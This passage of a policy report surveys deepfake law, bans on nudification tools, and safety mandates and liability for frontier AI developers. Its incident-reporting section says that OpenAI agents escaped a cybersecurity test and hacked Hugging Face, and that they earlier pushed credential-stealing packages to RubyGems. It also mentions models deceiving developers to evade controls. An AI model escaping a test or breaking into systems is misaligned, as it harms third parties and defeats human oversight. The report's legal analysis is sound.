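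Reporting a deepfake to the police has two advantages over suing. The police can search for the culprit at public expense, and the threat of prison can deter people who have no money to pay damages. The police can trace the culprit more easily if the AI company keeps records and cooperates. Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for using the chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children, in some cases after reports from X.

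### Suing the person responsible

Anna can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records on the account. Those records may lead to an internet provider, which can name the customer. This can take months, and it may fail if the account holder used a foreign privacy service.

She then needs a legal claim that fits. Peng and Lee (2025), in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*, conclude that the existing American claims fit deepfakes badly:

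- **Defamation** requires a false statement of fact that damages her reputation. If viewers can tell that the image is fake, a court may decide that it states no fact. A label that protects viewers from deception could therefore weaken her case.
- **False light** covers highly offensive false portrayals, but not every state recognises it. She must also show that the publisher knew the portrayal was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
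- **The right of publicity** usually covers only commercial uses, such as fake endorsements. Some states also require that her identity already had commercial value, which few teachers could show.
- **Intentional infliction of emotional distress** requires extreme and outrageous conduct, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to online harms.

State legislatures have filled some of these gaps. By mid-2025, 47 states had at least one law on deepfakes, and most had made it a crime to create or distribute sexual ones. Anna's right to sue still depends heavily on where she lives.

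The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill before the US Congress, would give her a federal claim. She could sue anyone who knowingly made the image with intent to disclose it, shared it, or asked for it and received it. She would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored that possibility. She could also sue over an image that nobody had shared, if its maker also knew that it was likely to harm her or recklessly ignored that risk. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

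She could claim either her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed $150,000, which rises to $250,000 if the case involves sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the image, and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have 10 years to sue from the day she discovered the violation.

Because the sum is fixed, Anna does not have to put a price on her humiliation. Like the multiplied damages discussed earlier, a fixed sum can also make up for a low chance that the maker is sued. If her losses were $30,000 and he had a one in five chance of having to pay, damages of $150,000 would make his expected payment equal to her losses. But if he is a student with only $5,000, his expected payment is $1,000, however large the award.

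The Senate passed the bill in January 2026. Supporters include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, which argues that the bill would not discourage lawful speech because it targets the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis opposed an earlier version in 2024, warning that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a great many lawsuits. The House had not voted by 2 December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, warns in its appeal *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill will have to start again if the House does not pass it before Congress adjourns.

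### Suing the platform or the AI company

A platform is easier to find than an anonymous user and can usually afford to pay. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most claims over what their users post, so Anna would probably lose a suit against one early on.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would get around this by giving everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, because Section 230 does not block intellectual property claims. The right would also cover non-sexual deepfakes and last for up to 70 years after death, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that a platform would be liable if it hosted a replica knowing that the person had not consented. Damages would start at $5,000 per work, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove replicas could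 owe up to $750,000 for each one.

YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill, and a Senate committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September its supporters tried to pass it without a formal vote, which any senator can prevent. Ted Cruz objected, arguing that it might cover satire, such as articles in The Onion, or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, though the bill exempts parody, news and documentaries. Cruz had voted for it in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

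Anna could also sue the company whose AI model produced the image. The company has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because its own system generated the content, but the law is unsettled. She would have to identify the tool and show, for example, that its design was defective because it lacked a reasonable safeguard. Several people are suing Grok's developer, xAI, over such images, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, according to Techdirt. These cases could take years, but a developer has far more money than most of its users.

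### Rights to sue in other countries

| Law | What the victim must show | What the victim can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | A realistic intimate fake, and a defendant who knew of or recklessly ignored the lack of consent | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual losses and profits; legal fees; deletion | Passed the Senate; no House vote by 2 December 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | An unauthorised, highly realistic replica of a voice or likeness | $5,000 to $750,000 per work | Passed committee; blocked on the Senate floor |
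| China's Civil Code | Unauthorised use of a likeness or voice, and resulting harm | Compensation, an apology and an order to stop | In force since 2021 |
| Singapore's Protection from Harassment Act | Harassment | A protection order and damages for distress | In force |
| Denmark's likeness right | A realistic digital imitation shared without consent | Removal, and compensation under ordinary Danish law | Proposed by the government in 2025 |

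Chinese law requires the least proof from the victim. The Civil Code protects likeness, voice and reputation as "personality rights". Peng and Lee compare this to strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove that the content was false or that the defendant meant harm. The Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) to a voice actor whose voice a company had used to train an AI product. In a criminal case, a court sentenced a man to more than seven years in prison for making and distributing deepfake pornography. Civil suits are still fairly uncommon, because China relies mainly on regulators and on duties for platforms.

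Singapore has no general right to privacy or publicity, so victims there have depended on defamation and harassment laws. Officials can order platforms to remove or correct some deepfakes, which is faster than a lawsuit but doesn't compensate the victim. In November 2025 Singapore's parliament passed a law that creates new rights to sue over online harms and a commission to help victims.

Like NO FAKES, Denmark's proposal would give everyone, not just performers, control over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice. It makes an exception for parody and satire.

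### What a court order cannot reach

Liability is better suited to intimate deepfakes than to many other AI harms because most of the harm falls on one person, who can recognise herself in the image. She also knows better than any regulator or platform whether she consented.

Suing is difficult because the person who made the image is often anonymous or too poor to pay damages, and hundreds of strangers may have shared it. Paris Hilton says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). Even if she could identify everyone who made or shared them, she could not sue them all. If Anna wins, the court can order the defendant to delete his copy, but the order does not bind a stranger who saved the image before the trial.

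Dean Ball still favours acting after the harm. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, he argues that states should make users who spread malicious deepfakes civilly or criminally liable. He opposes requiring AI developers and platforms to prevent deceptive content, because this may be technically impossible and the requirement would then create only an illusion of safety. Such mandates could also lock in current technology. He thinks a law that responds to a demonstrated harm is easier to enforce, but that no law will eliminate the problem.

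His objection is a good argument against a duty to detect every deepfake, since detectors miss some fakes and flag some genuine videos. It is a much weaker argument against a takedown duty, because the victim finds the image and the platform only has to delete it. Criminal penalties partly answer the worry about makers who cannot pay, but they don't help when nobody can find the maker.

Peng and Lee argue that tort law depends on an identifiable wrongdoer and a traceable injury, and that anonymous deepfakes often provide neither. They propose that platforms keep their immunity only if they take reasonable precautions, such as using detection tools and responding promptly to credible complaints. This would give victims a defendant who can pay. But platforms would not know exactly what courts considered reasonable, and cautious ones might remove too much.

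### Removing the wrong content

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a reason to remove lawful content. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removing content unless it is clearly lawful.

Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being justified, and that the FTC would have a 10% chance of penalising it for wrongly refusing. Keeping the post would cost the platform an expected $265 in penalties, far more than most posts earn. Removing posts on this basis could hurt an adult performer whose own videos are reported by a rival, or a journalist whose report includes a newsworthy image. The removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern, although the criminal offence does.

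There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because the duty took effect only in May. The best comparison is with copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of copyright removal requests, mostly to Google's search engine. They found about 30% of the requests potentially problematic, and in one case in 25 the material did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. The study did not measure how many doubtful requests led to wrongful removals. Companies' automated systems sent most of the requests, so people reporting intimate images of themselves may make fewer mistakes.

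Copyright law lets people whose posts are removed object and ask the platform to restore them, but the Take It Down Act has no such procedure. The NO FAKES bill would add one for replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, calls that procedure unworkable and predicts that the bill would still lead platforms to remove lawful content aggressively. Appeals over intimate images would need safeguards, because restoring a deepfake while the platform investigated would expose the victim again. The platform could keep the image offline during the appeal, and the law could penalise people who knowingly make false requests.

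## Do bans on the tools work better, and which rule fits which harm?

Taking down one sexual deepfake doesn't stop anyone from making another, so in 2026 the European Union, Britain and Minnesota banned the "nudify" tools that produce such images. These bans are safety mandates, because officials can act against a supplier without waiting for a victim to come forward.

### What the bans cover

The EU introduced its ban through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but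 apps still online* (2026).

A supplier breaks the law if it offers a system whose purpose is to make such material. The supplier of a general image generator breaks it only if users can foreseeably get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the supplier has not installed reasonable safeguards. For general generators, the ban therefore resembles a negligence rule, except that nobody has to be hurt first. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the official reasons for the law.

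The ban does not apply to cartoons, to people nobody could identify, or to pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. It would usually not cover a fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini. The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use limits this ban as well as the labelling duty.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime in England and Wales, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt or supply something for generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant did so for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and company directors who agreed to the offence are personally liable. Defendants are acquitted if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The offence also covers British citizens and companies acting abroad, but it will be hard to enforce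 against a foreign owner who never comes to Britain.

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to *Nudification technology*, by the legislative analysts Davis and Pampuch (2026), the law prohibits the owner of a website, app or program from letting people use it to nudify a picture, unless the tool requires substantial technical or artistic skill. Victims can sue the company for damages, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation. Of the three laws, this comes closest to Shavell's joint use of a mandate and liability. The EU leaves compensation to national law.

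### The first day of the EU ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, so even blocking them completely in the EU would affect only about a sixth of their traffic. The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU.

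Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. The sites' main precaution seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent. Under the EU's recitals, a tool built to make such images should collect and demonstrate consent reliably, which a ticked box can hardly do.

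The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist. A regulator would have the same difficulty. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or letting them run tests with real pictures that volunteers donate.

Results from the first day can't show how well the ban will eventually work, but they show where enforcement will be hard. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside the largest platforms. National authorities supervise most small independent sites, and Austria had not yet named its authority when the ban began, according to the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). A modest fine may deter an owner with little money, but an anonymous owner in another country can ignore a fine as easily as a court judgment.

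### Free speech and the Minnesota law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the state's ban took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For example, it said a satirical picture of bare-chested politicians, including the president, could count as nudification because the law treats the breast as an intimate part, News From The States reported. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

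A federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He said xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, which suggested that it did not face irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

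Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, expects the state to lose, although he thinks people should shun nudification apps and Grok's use of them. He compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing real private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The earlier law passed that test because it punished only people who intentionally shared an image without consent and exempted journalism, medical treatment and other legitimate uses. The 2026 ban applies to the tool, whatever a user intends to do with the image.

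The EU's lawmakers seem to have anticipated this objection. They limited their ban to realistic images made of identifiable people without their consent, and they ask suppliers of general image generators only for reasonable safeguards. A similarly narrow American law might have a better chance in court, though American courts protect speech more strongly than European ones.

Courts have been tougher on mandates covering election deepfakes. One California law banned distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and another required large platforms to remove or label such content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both, ruling that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform requirement conflicted with platforms' immunity under Section 230.

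Other states' laws may survive. At least 22 states had restricted election deepfakes by April 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Minnesota's law had so far withstood a challenge.

The First Amendment also limits liability. For example, public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But a mandate is more likely to forbid satire by accident, because a legislature has to describe in advance every image it wants to forbid, while a court in a damages suit judges an image that already exists.

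### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, let users edit pictures with Grok. Many users asked it to undress people. According to one estimate cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The table lists the main responses.

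| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation into X, with a maximum fine of 10% of worldwide revenue |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI |
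| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk | Sued xAI over sexual images of her |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Ordered xAI to stop producing such images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X, with a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover |
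| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO | Opened an investigation into X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into X |

X made its main change 16 days after the start of the period the estimate covers, long before a lawsuit could have reached judgment and before any of these investigations could have produced a fine. If legal pressure mattered in January, it worked through the threat of penalties.

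The timing cannot show which threat worked, or whether any did. Within a week, X faced regulators in Europe and California, hostile press coverage, and American senators who wanted Apple and Google to remove its app. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. All of this pushed X toward restrictions, and X applied its main restriction to users everywhere, so no unaffected country can serve as a comparison. The Commission's formal proceedings and the two data protection inquiries came after the change, but X may have expected them, just as it may have expected lawsuits.

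The episode does show how the legal regimes differ. Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI, which supplied the AI, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. The Commission could examine how X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In the United States, the federal duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours did not begin until May, which left state officials and private plaintiffs to act.

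Lawmakers then filled some of the gaps. In February it became an offence in Britain to create a fake intimate image or ask someone to create one. The offence had been waiting to take effect since the previous summer, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the Grok controversy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the EU's ban, and the member states' governments added it to their negotiating position in March. Yet the ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry, because they showed people in swimwear.

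Minnesota offers slightly better evidence that a mandate can change a product. According to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI altered Grok in the state after the ban took effect and before the judge's September ruling. A change limited to the state with the ban is easier to attribute to the law than a worldwide change during a scandal. It does not show how many abusive images the law prevented, or how many lawful ones xAI blocked to be safe.

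### Four harms compared

Intimate images are only one of the harms that synthetic media can cause. The table scores four of these harms on the four conditions from the theory and on reversibility. The scores are rough because nobody has measured these conditions precisely.

| | Intimate images | Impersonation fraud | Election deception | Loss of trust in genuine media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Fair: the victim often finds the image but not its maker | Poor: the loss is obvious, but the fraudster and the tool are not | Mixed: public fakes are easy to find, but their effect on votes is not | Very poor: no single fake causes the harm |
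| **Ability to pay** | Poor for users and small sites, good for large companies | Poor for most fraudsters, good for banks and large AI companies | Mixed: campaigns can often pay, anonymous posters usually cannot | Nobody identifiable would have to pay |
| **Diffuseness** | Low | Low, but many losses are too small for a lawsuit | High for voters, low for the candidate shown | Very high |
| **Information** | The victim knows about consent, the developer about safeguards | Developers and banks know more than victims | The candidate knows the facts, but nobody knows the effect | Developers and camera makers know where files come from |
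| **Reversibility** | Poor: copies survive | Fair: someone can repay the money | Poor once people have voted | Probably poor |
| **Theory favours** | Standards for tools and a takedown duty, plus liability | Standards for cloning tools, plus liability for companies that could have stopped the fraud | A narrow mandate that works before the vote | Marking and signed records of origin |
| **In use** | Tool bans, takedown duties, criminal law and some rights to sue | Criminal law and, in Britain, repayment by banks | Bans and labels in many US states; deepfake labels in the EU | Marking mandates in the EU, China and California |

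Governments have adopted most of the measures that the theory recommends for intimate images, but rarely all in the same jurisdiction. The United States has a federal duty to take the images down but no federal ban on the tools that make them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU has banned the tools but sets no fixed deadline for removing the images. A tool ban reduces the number of images people make, and a takedown duty limits the spread of those they still make, so each would be useful where the other already exists.

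Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of only eight of them were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Gateway sites generate nothing themselves, so a ban on AI systems may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the law to include them explicitly.

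The gap between theory and practice is widest for fraud. The EU requires voice-cloning companies to mark their audio, but someone who answers a phone call has no detector to check for the mark. Requiring companies to check that the speaker consented to the cloning would work before the call, yet legislators have concentrated on labels. In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno describes how an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video conference with deepfakes. He argues for verifying people's identity in advance instead of moderating content afterwards.

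Britain has put much of the cost on banks. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks each pay half. Victims don't need to find the fraudster or prove that anyone used AI, and the banks have the money to repay them and can delay suspicious transfers. But the rule gives a voice-cloning company no reason to be more careful, because the company doesn't share the cost. The rule also wouldn't cover a large company such as Arup.

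In theory, the case for a mandate against election deception is strong, because the harm is diffuse and hard to reverse. In the United States, however, free-speech law limits how far legislatures can go. In the economic model, an overbroad rule is a drawback to weigh against accidents, but a court may strike the rule down even if it does more good than harm. A ban on false information about when, where and how to vote would be safer legally. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban would cover the cloned Biden call in New Hampshire, if the call misled people about the rules, but not a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate could sue over the video, but probably too late to affect the election result.

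For the loss of trust in genuine media, practice largely follows theory, since governments rely on marking, however patchy the resulting labels are.

### Tools that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. At least two of the sites in Mantzarlis's investigation sent users' photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ban can still apply to such websites, but it does little about a model run on a private computer, because there are no company logs and inspectors cannot see it being used.

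The model's developer may escape liability too. The EU's rule for general systems applies only if users can produce the forbidden images without significant technical modification, and retraining a model on pornography is arguably such a modification. The developer also cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded, and the recitals allow for this by judging corrective measures in light of how the developer released the system. Minnesota's exception for tools that require substantial skill could also exempt an open-weight model, though not a simple website built on it. Britain's offence covers adapting a tool, so it could apply to a programmer who retrains a model to produce nudes.

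Restricting a few large companies would not keep such models off the internet. Romero-Moreno notes that open-source video generators remained available after OpenAI closed its video app Sora in March 2026. One of them, Open-Sora 2.0, cost only $200,000 to train, according to its developers.

Most users probably still prefer a website to running a model themselves, and websites depend on other companies. The nudification sites relied on Cloudflare and Google services, and Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. Shultz and colleagues propose requiring app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and making them liable if they fail to prevent abuse. Britain can already prosecute a host that learns a customer has stored a nudification tool on its servers and does not promptly remove it. Unlike the sites' owners,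 these companies are easy to find and can pay. But they might drop lawful customers, such as adult performers or artists, to avoid the risk.

Neither these duties nor a tool ban would stop someone who has already downloaded a model and uses it alone. Britain's offence of creating a fake intimate image applies to that person, but the police are unlikely to learn of the image unless its maker shares it.

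## What mandates and what liability do frontier developers face today?

Frontier developers face safety mandates in the European Union and California, and will face them in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The United States has no federal law of this kind. If a model causes harm, American courts mostly apply the same negligence and product liability law to its developer as to any other company. The EU's new product liability rules, rewritten with software in mind, apply from 9 December 2026.

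### Four safety mandates

These laws use the computing power spent on training a model as a rough measure of its capability, counted in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which places the strictest duties on its developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

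| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | Duties from 2 August 2025 (2027 for models released earlier); fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who must act** | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, though only those with over $500 million in annual revenue need a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
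| **Main duties** | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
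| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a required annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

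The EU can impose much larger fines than US states can. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, whereas New York can fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

Most of these duties concern disclosure. Unlike a building code, which sets the width of a fire exit, they do not set a level of safety that every model must reach. California can fine a large developer for breaking the promises in its safety framework, but the developer decides what to promise. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

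The EU comes closest to setting a safety standard, because developers must reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, a developer may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer writes itself.

### Incidents that the laws may miss

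The reporting duties are narrower than the table suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds it uncertain whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document is binding.

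It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that is not on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack. LawAI thinks the incident probably fell under the Act because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and went on sale that month. An attack by internal models alone might go unreported. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

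California's law has bigger gaps. It requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Loss of control over a model and theft of a model's weights count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third kind is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a developer to judge. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would usually not have to report it.

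A California executive order directs state agencies to recommend a broader definition that would include attacks like the one on Hugging Face. LawAI proposes a list of observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, that developers would have to report even if no harm followed.

It would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because more efficient training will soon produce highly capable models below the 10^26 threshold. This has apparently already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California law may not require the company to report an incident involving one of those models.

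California's reports also do little to help victims sue. A developer has to give only a "short and plain" description, the date, the reason for reporting and whether it was using the model internally. The public sees only an annual summary that combines all the reports, so someone who has not noticed the harm is unlikely to learn of it from the state.

### Liability in American courts

Most of the prominent injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. The Raine family's suit, filed in August 2025, accuses OpenAI of negligence and defective design. In November 2025, seven more suits in California blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of her son, who killed her and then himself.

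The Adams case is the most relevant to frontier risks, because the person who died was not the user. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also mostly be strangers to the developer. If a criminal used the model to carry out such an attack, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts sometimes hold a company responsible for another person's crime, but generally only if the crime was foreseeable and the company had a duty to guard against it.

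Victims of hacking have a further difficulty, because negligence law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers and the company spent $2 million investigating the breach and securing the servers, then to recover that money it would probably have to show that the agent had damaged its property. A court might not accept that copying data counts as damage.

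The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and lets some victims sue, but it mainly targets people who break in intentionally. A developer that told its agent to complete a test did not necessarily intend it to break into anything. LawAI believes prosecutors have an arguable case, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It recommends that Congress extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly cause an AI agent to gain unauthorised access.

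### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product, so plaintiffs don't have to argue that point as they still do in the US. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product, including defects that arise from later updates under its control.

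The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The victim must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the developer can rebut the presumption.

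Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a case like the Raines' could qualify. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and neither could an individual who lost only money to an AI-written fraud.

The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose behaviour often surprises even their developers. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

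The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped some victims whom the product rules exclude. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of a relevant duty led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend mostly on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

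### The dispute in Washington

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to help make safety standards binding. President Trump replied that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks left safety to the developers and said fears about AI were becoming "a panic".

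Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed case for relying on liability. According to *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026), he was responding to warnings from inside the industry, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was low but could be as high as 10%. Bessent said AI companies wanted protection from liability for a danger they were creating, and that the administration would not provide it. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he said, adding that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

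Bessent's argument is a good reason not to weaken liability, but it does little to justify relying on liability alone. This is especially true for the risk he was discussing, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A government could refuse companies a liability shield and still impose safety rules on them.

The administration itself soon issued something close to a mandate. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delays but did not specify a penalty, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Disclosure helps victims sue, but a warning without a clear legal penalty deters less than a reporting law with fines.

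Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak to deal with harm from AI agents. Courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays when an agent goes rogue. The customer who deploys the agent also shapes what it does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

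### Proposals to strengthen liability

To fill these gaps, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks.

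On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help parties in the position of Hugging Face or the Adams family, who had no contract with the developer.

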